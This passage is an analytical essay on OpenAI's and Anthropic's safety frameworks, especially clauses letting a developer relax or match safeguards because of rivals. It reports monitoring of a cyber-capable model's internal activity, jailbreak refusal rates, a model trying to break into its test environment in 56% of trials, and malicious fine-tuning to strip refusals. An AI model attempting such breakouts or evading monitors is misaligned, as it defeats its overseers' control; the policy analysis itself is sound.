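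Neither Tegmark's statement nor Marcus's addressed the conditions. OpenAI itself had cited avoiding a "race to the bottom" as its reason for promising to stay more protective than the rival, and that promise does slow a race down. If two developers both kept it and agreed on how to compare their safeguards, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's. But the promise does not prevent a race, because if careless developers keep getting worse, OpenAI can keep weakening its own safeguards while staying slightly more protective than they are. Marcus's point holds up well whatever one thinks of the conditions, since OpenAI can amend the whole document.

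Former staff were less hostile to the update than some of the coverage might suggest. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accused it of quietly reducing its commitments, but he was objecting to the removal of a requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models (existing models given further training), not to the provision about rivals. He was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

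The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed section 4.3 most fully, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought it could provide good incentives if everybody agreed on what counts as a dangerous capability. A company that released a reckless model would know that its competitors could then relax their safeguards too. It would gain less of an advantage, and OpenAI would publicly point out that it had acted irresponsibly. This is probably the best argument for OpenAI's claim that the provision reinforces good practice.

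The argument holds only if the reckless company cares how OpenAI responds. A developer that wants customers may dislike having OpenAI match its looser safeguards and draw attention to its failings, but one that publishes its weights on principle, or to win users abroad, may not mind at all. Threatening to loosen safeguards in response is also an odd deterrent when the followers' releases harm the public as well as the company that went first.

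Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to have to name the other developer and explain what that developer had done. He also wanted a trusted third party to confirm that OpenAI's protections included everything the rival's did and more, and that OpenAI's model was no more capable. Otherwise, two developers might each accuse the other of recklessness and both relax their safeguards. This could happen in good faith if one company had excellent monitoring and mediocre refusals, the other had the reverse, and each regarded its own strength as the one that matters.

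He also worried that the provision would make a convenient excuse, especially when the competitor was well behind. If a rival's model without safeguards can help with 10% of the steps in a dangerous project and OpenAI's can help with 60%, an attacker still gains a great deal from unrestricted access to OpenAI's. Both models might nevertheless fall within OpenAI's broad High category. Section 4.3 does not require the two to be equally capable, so preventing this problem again depends on the overall-risk condition.

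### Could a rival's release justify a "critical risk" model?

Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that presented "critical risk" if a rival laboratory had already released a similar one. They contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise to release nothing above medium risk.

They were right that section 4.3 covers Critical capability, since OpenAI names both High and Critical, but the rest of their reading does not fit the text. The provision applies only if a rival has a similar model and lacks comparable safeguards. It then allows OpenAI to adjust its own safeguards, subject to the three conditions, which is much narrower than permission to release a model.

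Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can release a Critical model regardless of what its rivals do, provided it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The 2023 limit of "medium" applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas High and Critical in the 2025 framework describe capability before safeguards. Comparing them directly therefore makes the change look larger than it was. Mowshowitz, who was critical of the new version, thought the two frameworks worked in much the same way on this point, with OpenAI adding safeguards until it considered the risk acceptable and then releasing the model.

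The reading is partly right, because a Critical model whose safeguards fell slightly short could become releasable if a rival had released a less safe one. The provision might also affect development. OpenAI lists the halt on developing Critical models among its safeguard guidelines, so a broad interpretation of section 4.3 would let it soften the halt in response to a rival's conduct. OpenAI has not said whether it interprets the provision that way.

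### The record since 2025 and the gpt-oss release

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under section 4.3. Public acknowledgement is one of the conditions for an adjustment, so if there was no announcement, OpenAI has either not used the provision or used it in breach of its own rules. The lack of an announcement is very weak evidence about section 4.2, which the Safety Advisory Group could have used in every release since April 2025 without announcing it.

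The clearest public example of OpenAI comparing a release with other developers' models came in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. The larger had about 117 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Publishing the weights made the usual safeguards largely irrelevant, because users could retrain the models to remove refusals, and OpenAI could not monitor their use or withdraw them.

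OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become if a malicious actor fine-tuned it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues described fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.

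The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's own o3, a closed model that the company had graded below High in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models already available, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said both findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

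The comparison with o3 is roughly an absolute test. If even the maliciously trained model stayed below High, the framework required no High safeguards, and OpenAI had nothing to adjust. The comparison with other open models is marginal-risk reasoning of the kind that section 4.2 allows for, and OpenAI, to its credit, disclosed it along with the method. But because the model passed the absolute test, the case does not show what OpenAI would do with a model that failed it and looked harmless only in comparison with competing models.

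The release also added gpt-oss to the baseline of existing open models against which the next developer could compare its own model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a possible trigger

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, may be the best candidate for a trigger so far. Moonshot released the model on October 23, 2026, and made its weights public on November 4. On December 3 it led the open-weight models on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

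Moonshot had tried to limit the model's use for hacking by removing cyberattack material from its training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article on the release, but the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%.

This may satisfy section 4.3. Moonshot is plausibly a frontier developer for the purpose, but it is less clear whether its model has High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that as being able to automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and a score on one test does not show this. However, OpenAI first treated one of its own models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, nine months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and open-weight models have generally trailed the leaders by months. Kimi K3.1 Pro may well have reached High, though nothing in its reported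 results suggests Critical.

Moonshot filtered its training data, which OpenAI's framework lists among the possible protections against misuse. Filtering remains more effective than refusals after a model's weights are published, because a user has to teach the model the missing skills and cannot simply unlock them. Even so, the two companies' safeguards are hard to call comparable. OpenAI requires strong protection of the weights of a High model, whereas Moonshot published its weights, so nobody can monitor how people use a downloaded copy or ban a user who abuses it.

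OpenAI could also confirm the facts with unusual confidence by downloading the model, training it on attack material as it once did with gpt-oss, and testing what it can do. This would take skilled staff and a fair amount of computing power, but no cooperation from Moonshot.

OpenAI could easily meet the condition of staying more protective than Moonshot, since any functioning monitoring system would be enough. The condition on overall risk would be the obstacle. For an OpenAI model about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company could argue that attackers already have an equivalent and that relaxing a filter would change little. It could not credibly say this of its best models, which can do things that Kimi cannot. Section 4.3 lets OpenAI adjust safeguards "in that capability area", which, read very literally, could allow it to weaken safeguards on a Critical model in response to a rival's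 High model. The word "accordingly" and the condition on overall risk both count against that reading.

So Kimi K3.1 Pro could reasonably trigger the provision for OpenAI's less capable models if testing showed that Kimi had reached High. OpenAI does not appear to have claimed this, and may have little to gain from doing so. Weaker safeguards would save some computing power and annoy fewer legitimate users, but publicly admitting that it had lowered them would be embarrassing, and Mowshowitz argued that such precautions are usually in a company's selfish interest anyway.

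### What OpenAI did about Astra

The case of Astra, a model that reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in 2026, gives a better idea of how OpenAI behaves when its own framework becomes burdensome. A security breach involving another unreleased OpenAI model had already led the company to tighten its research environments that summer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

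On August 7, the date of its first warning about Astra, the company began requiring monitoring whenever the model used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text a model produces at each step) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

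OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. For every 100 processors running Astra with tools, it needs about 20 more to monitor them. A competitor without such a policy could use those 20 for research or sell their capacity to customers. This kind of disadvantage makes a clause that allows a developer to relax its safeguards attractive.

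OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Four days later, it designated Astra as Critical. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI justified the coming release by pointing to its own safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

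An 8.5% failure rate on refusals would be alarming if refusals were the only protection, but OpenAI also added monitoring, treated risky accounts more strictly, and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI did not argue in its September 1 account that a rival had released something similar or worse.

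That is mildly reassuring, but it barely tested section 4.3, because OpenAI did not identify any rival model with Critical capability and weaker safeguards and so had no grounds to invoke the clause. The episode does show that OpenAI will accept weeks of delay and a substantial running cost for its safeguards. Accepting both would be harder while a competitor sold an equally capable model without such safeguards, and the episode does not show whether OpenAI would do so.

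OpenAI complied less exactly with the rest of the framework. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls. This is defensible, since for most of that month OpenAI had only failed to rule out Critical capability, not confirmed it, and was still writing the new requirements. But someone reading the framework plainly might have expected a complete pause.

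### The promised rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. That does not seem to have happened. OpenAI announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026, eleven days after its first warning about Astra, and released the model on September 3, apparently before finishing the rewrite.

OpenAI gave few details in its August announcement. It said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. It did not mention section 4.3 or the baseline factor in section 4.2. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters OpenAI felt an urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He may have meant only defending the world's software against other companies' models, but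 such development is also the situation in which a relaxing clause would begin to matter at the Critical level.

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but did not make clear whether this would replace the Preparedness Framework or exist alongside it, as its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal duties already does. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9. The 2025 provision therefore seems to have still been in place in early November, and OpenAI had not said whether it would keep the provision.

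The rewrite could change the provision's effect even if its wording stays the same. Section 4.3 applies to whatever safeguards OpenAI requires in a capability area. In 2025 these were mostly protections against malicious users, who can partly substitute a rival's unguarded model for OpenAI's. The new safeguards increasingly serve to contain OpenAI's own models during training. A rival's failure to contain its models doesn't make an escape from OpenAI less harmful, so the marginal-risk argument barely supports relaxing these protections. If OpenAI keeps section 4.3, it would do well to limit it to safeguards against misuse.

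## Anthropic's clauses, from permission to loosen to promises to match

Anthropic had a relaxing clause before OpenAI did. It put a narrow one into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and a much broader one into the second version a year later. In February 2026 it removed the clause, along with its commitment to pause when it could not make a model safe. It promised instead that in certain circumstances it would match careful competitors or wait.

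### The emergency clause of 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, or ASLs, each with its own required protections. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. In bold type on the second page, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

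The exception was in the rules for updating the document. Anthropic wrote that in "a situation of extreme emergency" it could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" developing AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely unless the actor was stopped, and AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

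This resembles a wartime emergency power. An ordinary competitor with a careless product would not have come close to triggering it. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions to help stop the bad actor, not on the marginal-risk grounds that the damage was already done. Elsewhere in the same document, it refused to count other companies' language models when assessing its own, although it allowed a model's safety level to fall if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find by other means.

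A week later METR, which had advised Anthropic on the policy, published its own account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR predicted that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks from AI. It also worried that such policies might slow down cautious developers while others rushed ahead, and recommended writing in some flexibility for that case. A developer that used the flexibility would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was "no longer safe". Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of these policies with METR in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes the METR passage as evidence that escape clauses were part of the plan from the beginning.

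### The broader footnote of 2024

Anthropic adopted something like METR's suggestion in footnote 18 of version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024. The footnote covers a case in which another developer passes, or is "on track to imminently pass, a Capability Threshold" without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions "pose a serious risk for the world". Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate that risk down to acceptable levels.

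Version 2.0 made the trigger far easier to meet. Suppose a well-known American company was six weeks away from finishing a model that could help people with a basic science degree make biological weapons, and its security was plainly worse than Anthropic required of itself. Version 1.0 would not have allowed any loosening, because the company is not a rogue state and global catastrophe is not imminent. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could have begun lowering its safeguards before the rival finished the model. Anthropic also no longer had to consult governments first, though it had to lobby one of them afterwards.

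The footnote relied on marginal risk, and Anthropic assumed that its marginal contribution would be small whenever the trigger was met, which is not always true. For one of the policy's two thresholds, AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic expected to need a strong case that its models were not pursuing misaligned goals. Even if a rival fails to control its own model, almost all of the danger from an uncontrolled model at Anthropic would be additional.

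OpenAI attached stricter conditions to its relaxing clause six months later. It must rigorously confirm the trigger, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Anthropic's footnote had none of these conditions and set no minimum level of protection. Unlike OpenAI, though, Anthropic promised to seek regulation. This promise is unusual, and it is sensible because a company that uses the exception should want to end the situation that justified it. But "invest significantly" could mean anything from a few meetings to a national campaign.

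The footnote is attached to the rule on amending the policy, under which the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic publishes the new text before it takes effect. Anthropic could already amend the policy for any reason, so the footnote gave it no new power. In it, Anthropic warned of one likely reason for an amendment and took on two related duties.

Version 2.0 tested whether a model had crossed Anthropic's weapons threshold by comparing what an attacker could do using the model with what the same attacker could do using the online resources of 2023. Rivals' models therefore could not affect whether Anthropic judged a capability dangerous, though a careless rival might change what Anthropic did about it.

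### Why many readers thought the pause was unconditional

In the summary of version 2.0, Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, and mentioned no exception. Further on, it said that if even interim measures could not make a model safe enough, it would withdraw the model from use, delete its weights if it could not secure them, and pause the training of comparable models. The footnote qualifying these commitments did not appear until page 12.

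The changelog listed eleven changes from version 1.0 but omitted the broader exception. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said that the company was "maintaining" its commitment. In March 2025, Anthropic opened version 2.1 with the same unqualified sentence. According to Anthropic employee Drake Thomas, staff had by then been able to read early discussion of something like the eventual version 3 for about two months.

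Employees reinforced this impression. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the sentence in bold, and wondered whether the critic had read the document. He also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

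Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects much of this exchange. Hubinger now says he was only describing where the policy drew its lines, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka answers that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Thomas concedes that the text of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented a "much more ironclad view" than version 3 reflects. He also concedes that this showed poor judgement and that he was among those at fault.

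Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always flagged that it might do so if other developers did not hold themselves to similar commitments. Footnote 18 did flag this, but the 2023 emergency clause hardly did, since it concerned rogue states. He admits that it was easy to get the impression of a stronger commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Even Habryka, his sharpest critic on the subject, accepts that Karnofsky himself had been clear and consistent. The footnotes made the pause commitment conditional, but Anthropic's summaries and several of its staff presented it as unconditional, and the company did little to correct them.

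### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates two sets of safeguards that Anthropic had previously presented together. The first contains Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic thinks would keep catastrophic risk low if every frontier developer followed them. Anthropic will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

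At the lowest threshold, the two sets are similar. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges and controls on who may bypass them. It expects these protections to satisfy its own recommendation for the industry.

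The gap is much wider for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights won't make anyone, including teams backed by the most capable states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about level 4 of 5 on a scale devised by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, examine its models for misaligned behaviour, improve its testing for jailbreaks and publish the results. These steps are useful, but a company could complete all of them and still have weights that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

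Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the risks from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks.

Anthropic has dropped its old commitment to pause. Semafor described it as a "binary trigger" that the company had replaced with more flexible responses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he did not consider the change a U-turn, and that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

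### The three scenarios in Appendix A

An appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors" contains what remains of the promise to delay. Its three scenarios are all matching clauses in the broad sense, because they require more of Anthropic when its rivals are careful or far behind.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence required | Duty | Delay promised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
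| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Meet or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as Anthropic can judge it | Yes, until Anthropic can do so |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about that safeguard | Make a "significant effort" to meet or exceed the standard | Not necessarily |

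In the first scenario, the duty to wait is harder to trigger than to end, because Anthropic has to wait only if there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, but may stop once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A pause also uses up the lead. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and considered anything under three months insignificant, a complete halt would last about five months, assuming competitors kept to their expected pace. If containing the risk took a year, Anthropic could go ahead before finishing that work. This limits what the promise can achieve, but it also limits what Anthropic would lose by keeping it, which makes it more believable that Anthropic would.

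The second scenario requires all the relevant competitors to have strong safety measures. Suppose three other companies are about to build highly capable models, and two have excellent safeguards while the third has almost none. Anthropic is not in the lead, and one competitor lacks strong safety measures, so neither promise to delay applies. The same is true if the third company's safeguards are good but secret.

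If the trigger is met, it is unclear whom Anthropic has to match. "These competitors" could mean the weakest, the strongest or some kind of average. Mowshowitz describes the standard as being only as responsible as the least responsible major rival, though he expects Anthropic to do much better in practice. His description is a little unfair, because the scenario wouldn't apply if a rival had poor safeguards, so even the weakest company in the comparison would have to be able to make a strong argument for safety. But Anthropic judges whether the argument is strong, and it acknowledges elsewhere in the policy that developers disagree about what a good safety argument looks like.

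The third scenario is the most modest and the most likely to matter soon, because it doesn't require a highly capable model. If a competitor found a way to block twice as many jailbreaks for a 1% increase in running costs, Anthropic would have to make a serious attempt to match that result. This duty applies even to an expensive safeguard if Anthropic could adopt it for about the same cost or effort as the competitor, but not if it would cost Anthropic much more.

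Anthropic itself decides whether any of the three scenarios applies. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, makes judgement calls about how to interpret it. Appendix A does not require the company to announce that a scenario has begun, or to explain why it thinks none has. An outsider who sees that Anthropic has not slowed down therefore cannot tell whether it looked for evidence about its competitors and found too little, or did not look very hard.

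### The bar for a "highly capable" model

Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could take over or enormously speed up the work of large, leading research groups in fields that affect international security or the balance of power between countries. For the time being, Anthropic would test this only in AI research, by assessing whether the model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

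Anthropic had used the same measure in version 2.0. It estimated that each year the computing power used to train leading models had grown by a factor of 4.2, better algorithms had contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training had contributed a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give a factor of roughly 35 a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be a factor of 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

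The earlier policies also had a lower threshold, for a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold, which left the next one much further away. Anthropic did not use the rewrite to avoid addressing the risk, since it had already decided to publish a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk without waiting for a clear answer on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

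It has moved twice since then. In version 3.1, from April 2, 2026, Anthropic set two alternative tests. A model would meet the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It would meet the second if AI progress ran at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, automation was plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend could lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one, so a normal ninefold improvement per year would become eighty-one-fold.

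In version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic made the second test harder to meet. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate the company observed over an extended period before AI contributed significantly to research. For example, suppose the historical rate was ninefold a year, and progress would by now have slowed to threefold without AI but continues at ninefold with AI doing much of the work. Under version 3.1 this could count as a doubling, because ninefold is two years of threefold progress in one year. Under version 3.4 progress would have to reach eighty-one-fold a year.

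Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic, self-reinforcing acceleration, and that a steady trend may continue if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. This is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but it is less suitable as the trigger for a duty to be careful, since a company whose models already do most of its research could face serious dangers from sabotage while the overall trend looks ordinary.

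### Going ahead on marginal risk

Version 3.0 still allows the reasoning in the old footnote. Anthropic may continue with a dangerous model partly on the grounds that other companies' systems already pose similar risks. A specific rival no longer needs to have crossed a specific threshold first, and the limits on Anthropic are now mainly procedural.

If Anthropic finds that AI systems such as its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must cover four more subjects. Anthropic has to compare its models' abilities and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. The last requirement is weaker than the 2024 promise, because Anthropic must report its advocacy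 but the policy does not say that it must invest significantly in any.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Williams and Freund say this approval is required whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but under the policy that lower threshold triggers only the additional disclosures. Marginal risk could be part of the basis for a decision without playing a major role in it, and the executives who want to proceed would usually be the first to judge whether its role was major.

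Even so, this is a better safeguard than footnote 18, because the Trust can now refuse, whereas under the footnote it was only consulted. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. Publishing such a statement would give governments and journalists something definite to respond to.

### From a high starting point to a low one

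Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), say the main change is in where Anthropic starts. Under the old policy, it started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with less demanding safeguards for future models and will add stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

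As with relaxing and matching clauses in general, the difference matters most when evidence about competitors is poor. Suppose Anthropic has a model that calls for protection against theft by foreign states, but providing it would mean a nine-month delay, and Anthropic cannot find out how well its two closest competitors protect their weights. Under version 2.0, it would have had no grounds to use the footnote and should have waited. Under version 3.0, it may continue because it has neither strong evidence that its competitors are careful nor clear evidence that it is ahead.

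Mowshowitz also points out that the old clause applied when another developer had crossed a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic can now be the first to cross one, as long as its lead is too small or too uncertain to trigger the first scenario.

### Revisions and use since February 2026

Anthropic has left the three scenarios unchanged through version 3.4, apart from the changes to the definition of a highly capable model. In version 3.1 it added a reminder that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It presented this as a clarification after readers asked about the wording. The addition makes the policy sound more cautious but does not require Anthropic to pause.

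Under version 3.2, from April 29, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. This could matter a good deal if Anthropic ever asks the Trust to approve a decision based on marginal risk, since the trustees would not have to rely entirely on the company's own analysis. Version 3.3, from May 26, revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

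In version 3.4, Anthropic reduced the number of staff guaranteed to see the complete reports. Previously, all employees with regular clearance received the final unredacted text. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The sensitive material may well include comparisons with competitors, in which case fewer employees will be able to object to them.

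There is little sign that Anthropic has used any of these provisions. Its log of policy updates, which runs to the end of May 2026, contains no declaration that one of the scenarios applied. The July 2026 policy still states that the situation that motivated the rewrite, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic wrote that sentence in February and may simply have carried it over, but it would probably have removed the sentence if it had since justified a decision by pointing to reckless competitors.

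The same sentence suggests that Anthropic never invoked the 2024 relaxing clause either. Anthropic foresaw that its commitments would become too burdensome and rewrote them in advance.

### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting the policy when it did. It had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would produce clear evidence of danger that it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

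The later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes the highest level on its security scale, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

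Karnofsky makes a more personal and more detailed case. He thinks a company should aim for the greatest reduction in risk for a given amount of harm to its business, because demands that do a lot of commercial harm and achieve little will discredit safety work. His main example of success is ASL-3. The old policy pushed many parts of Anthropic to work together to make its models resistant to certain jailbreaks. They had to build classifiers into products, deal with customers whose legitimate requests the classifiers blocked, and persuade partners to run the same protections. He doubts this would have happened without the policy. He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

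The next levels failed that test. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that, within two years, the company would reach capabilities that most people understood the policy to say required protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either on its own.

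This gave everyone involved an incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because finding that it had could stop the company's work for years. Staff might choose tests that the model was likely to fail, or demand unusually strong proof of danger. The public would then get a falsely reassuring account of the risk, which could do more harm than a frank report from a company that carried on anyway. Karnofsky believed the old requirements were already damaging Anthropic's risk assessments.

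The argument is persuasive about the old policy, but the new one has a milder form of the same problem. If Anthropic declares a model highly capable, both promises to delay can apply, and it must get an outside review if the Risk Report is significantly redacted. It therefore still has reasons not to declare this. It also has a new reason to be unsure about its lead, because clear evidence of a lead would oblige it to slow down.

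Karnofsky also denies that a voluntary pause was ever a central goal. He wanted such policies to hasten the development of safeguards, try out rules that governments could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He does not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, so he sees little harm in admitting it.

### Trust and licence for others

Most of the prominent critics did not want Anthropic to pause merely because it had once promised to. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz largely agrees and thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before the old commitments came due.

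They question whether Anthropic's commitments can still be believed. No court enforces a voluntary commitment, so it binds a company only if breaking it would hurt the company, for example by losing it the goodwill of its employees or the confidence of governments. If Anthropic can drop its best-known commitment with only modest harm to itself, its competitors have less reason to expect it to honour Appendix A when a delay would be expensive. Mowshowitz wants the company to call such provisions intentions rather than commitments. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replies that the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that the new promises still carry some weight, particularly those that let outsiders check its account of the risks.

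Several critics say that people relied on the old policy when deciding whether to work for or support Anthropic. Karnofsky accepts that this is probably partly true but has been surprised by how few specific examples he has seen. One commenter on his post complained that the discussion had overlooked the financial interests of Anthropic's leaders, and of Karnofsky himself, who is married to Anthropic's president. Those interests are a reason to prefer commitments that do not depend on the company's own judgement, though they do not make his arguments wrong.

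The other main objection is that Anthropic has given its competitors an excuse to do less for safety. Mowshowitz expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to encourage those who wanted to press ahead regardless. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that even one company insisting on positive proof that its models are safe is valuable, because otherwise releasing models without proof becomes the industry norm. Another challenged the division of developers into cautious and incautious ones, arguing that caution depends on what a company does, so a cautious developer that speeds up to keep pace with a reckless one is no longer cautious.

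That last point weakens Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, which assumes that a careful company will do more good at the frontier than its rivals would in its place. If Anthropic has to match its rivals' pace and take on much of their risk to stay there, the remaining benefits are its safety research, its influence on policy and any extra precautions it can take without falling behind. These benefits may be large, but Anthropic has to provide evidence that they are.

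Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports, but told TIME he worried that without a fixed threshold at which development stops, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. The old policy at least set a point at which Anthropic would have had to stop or explain itself.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

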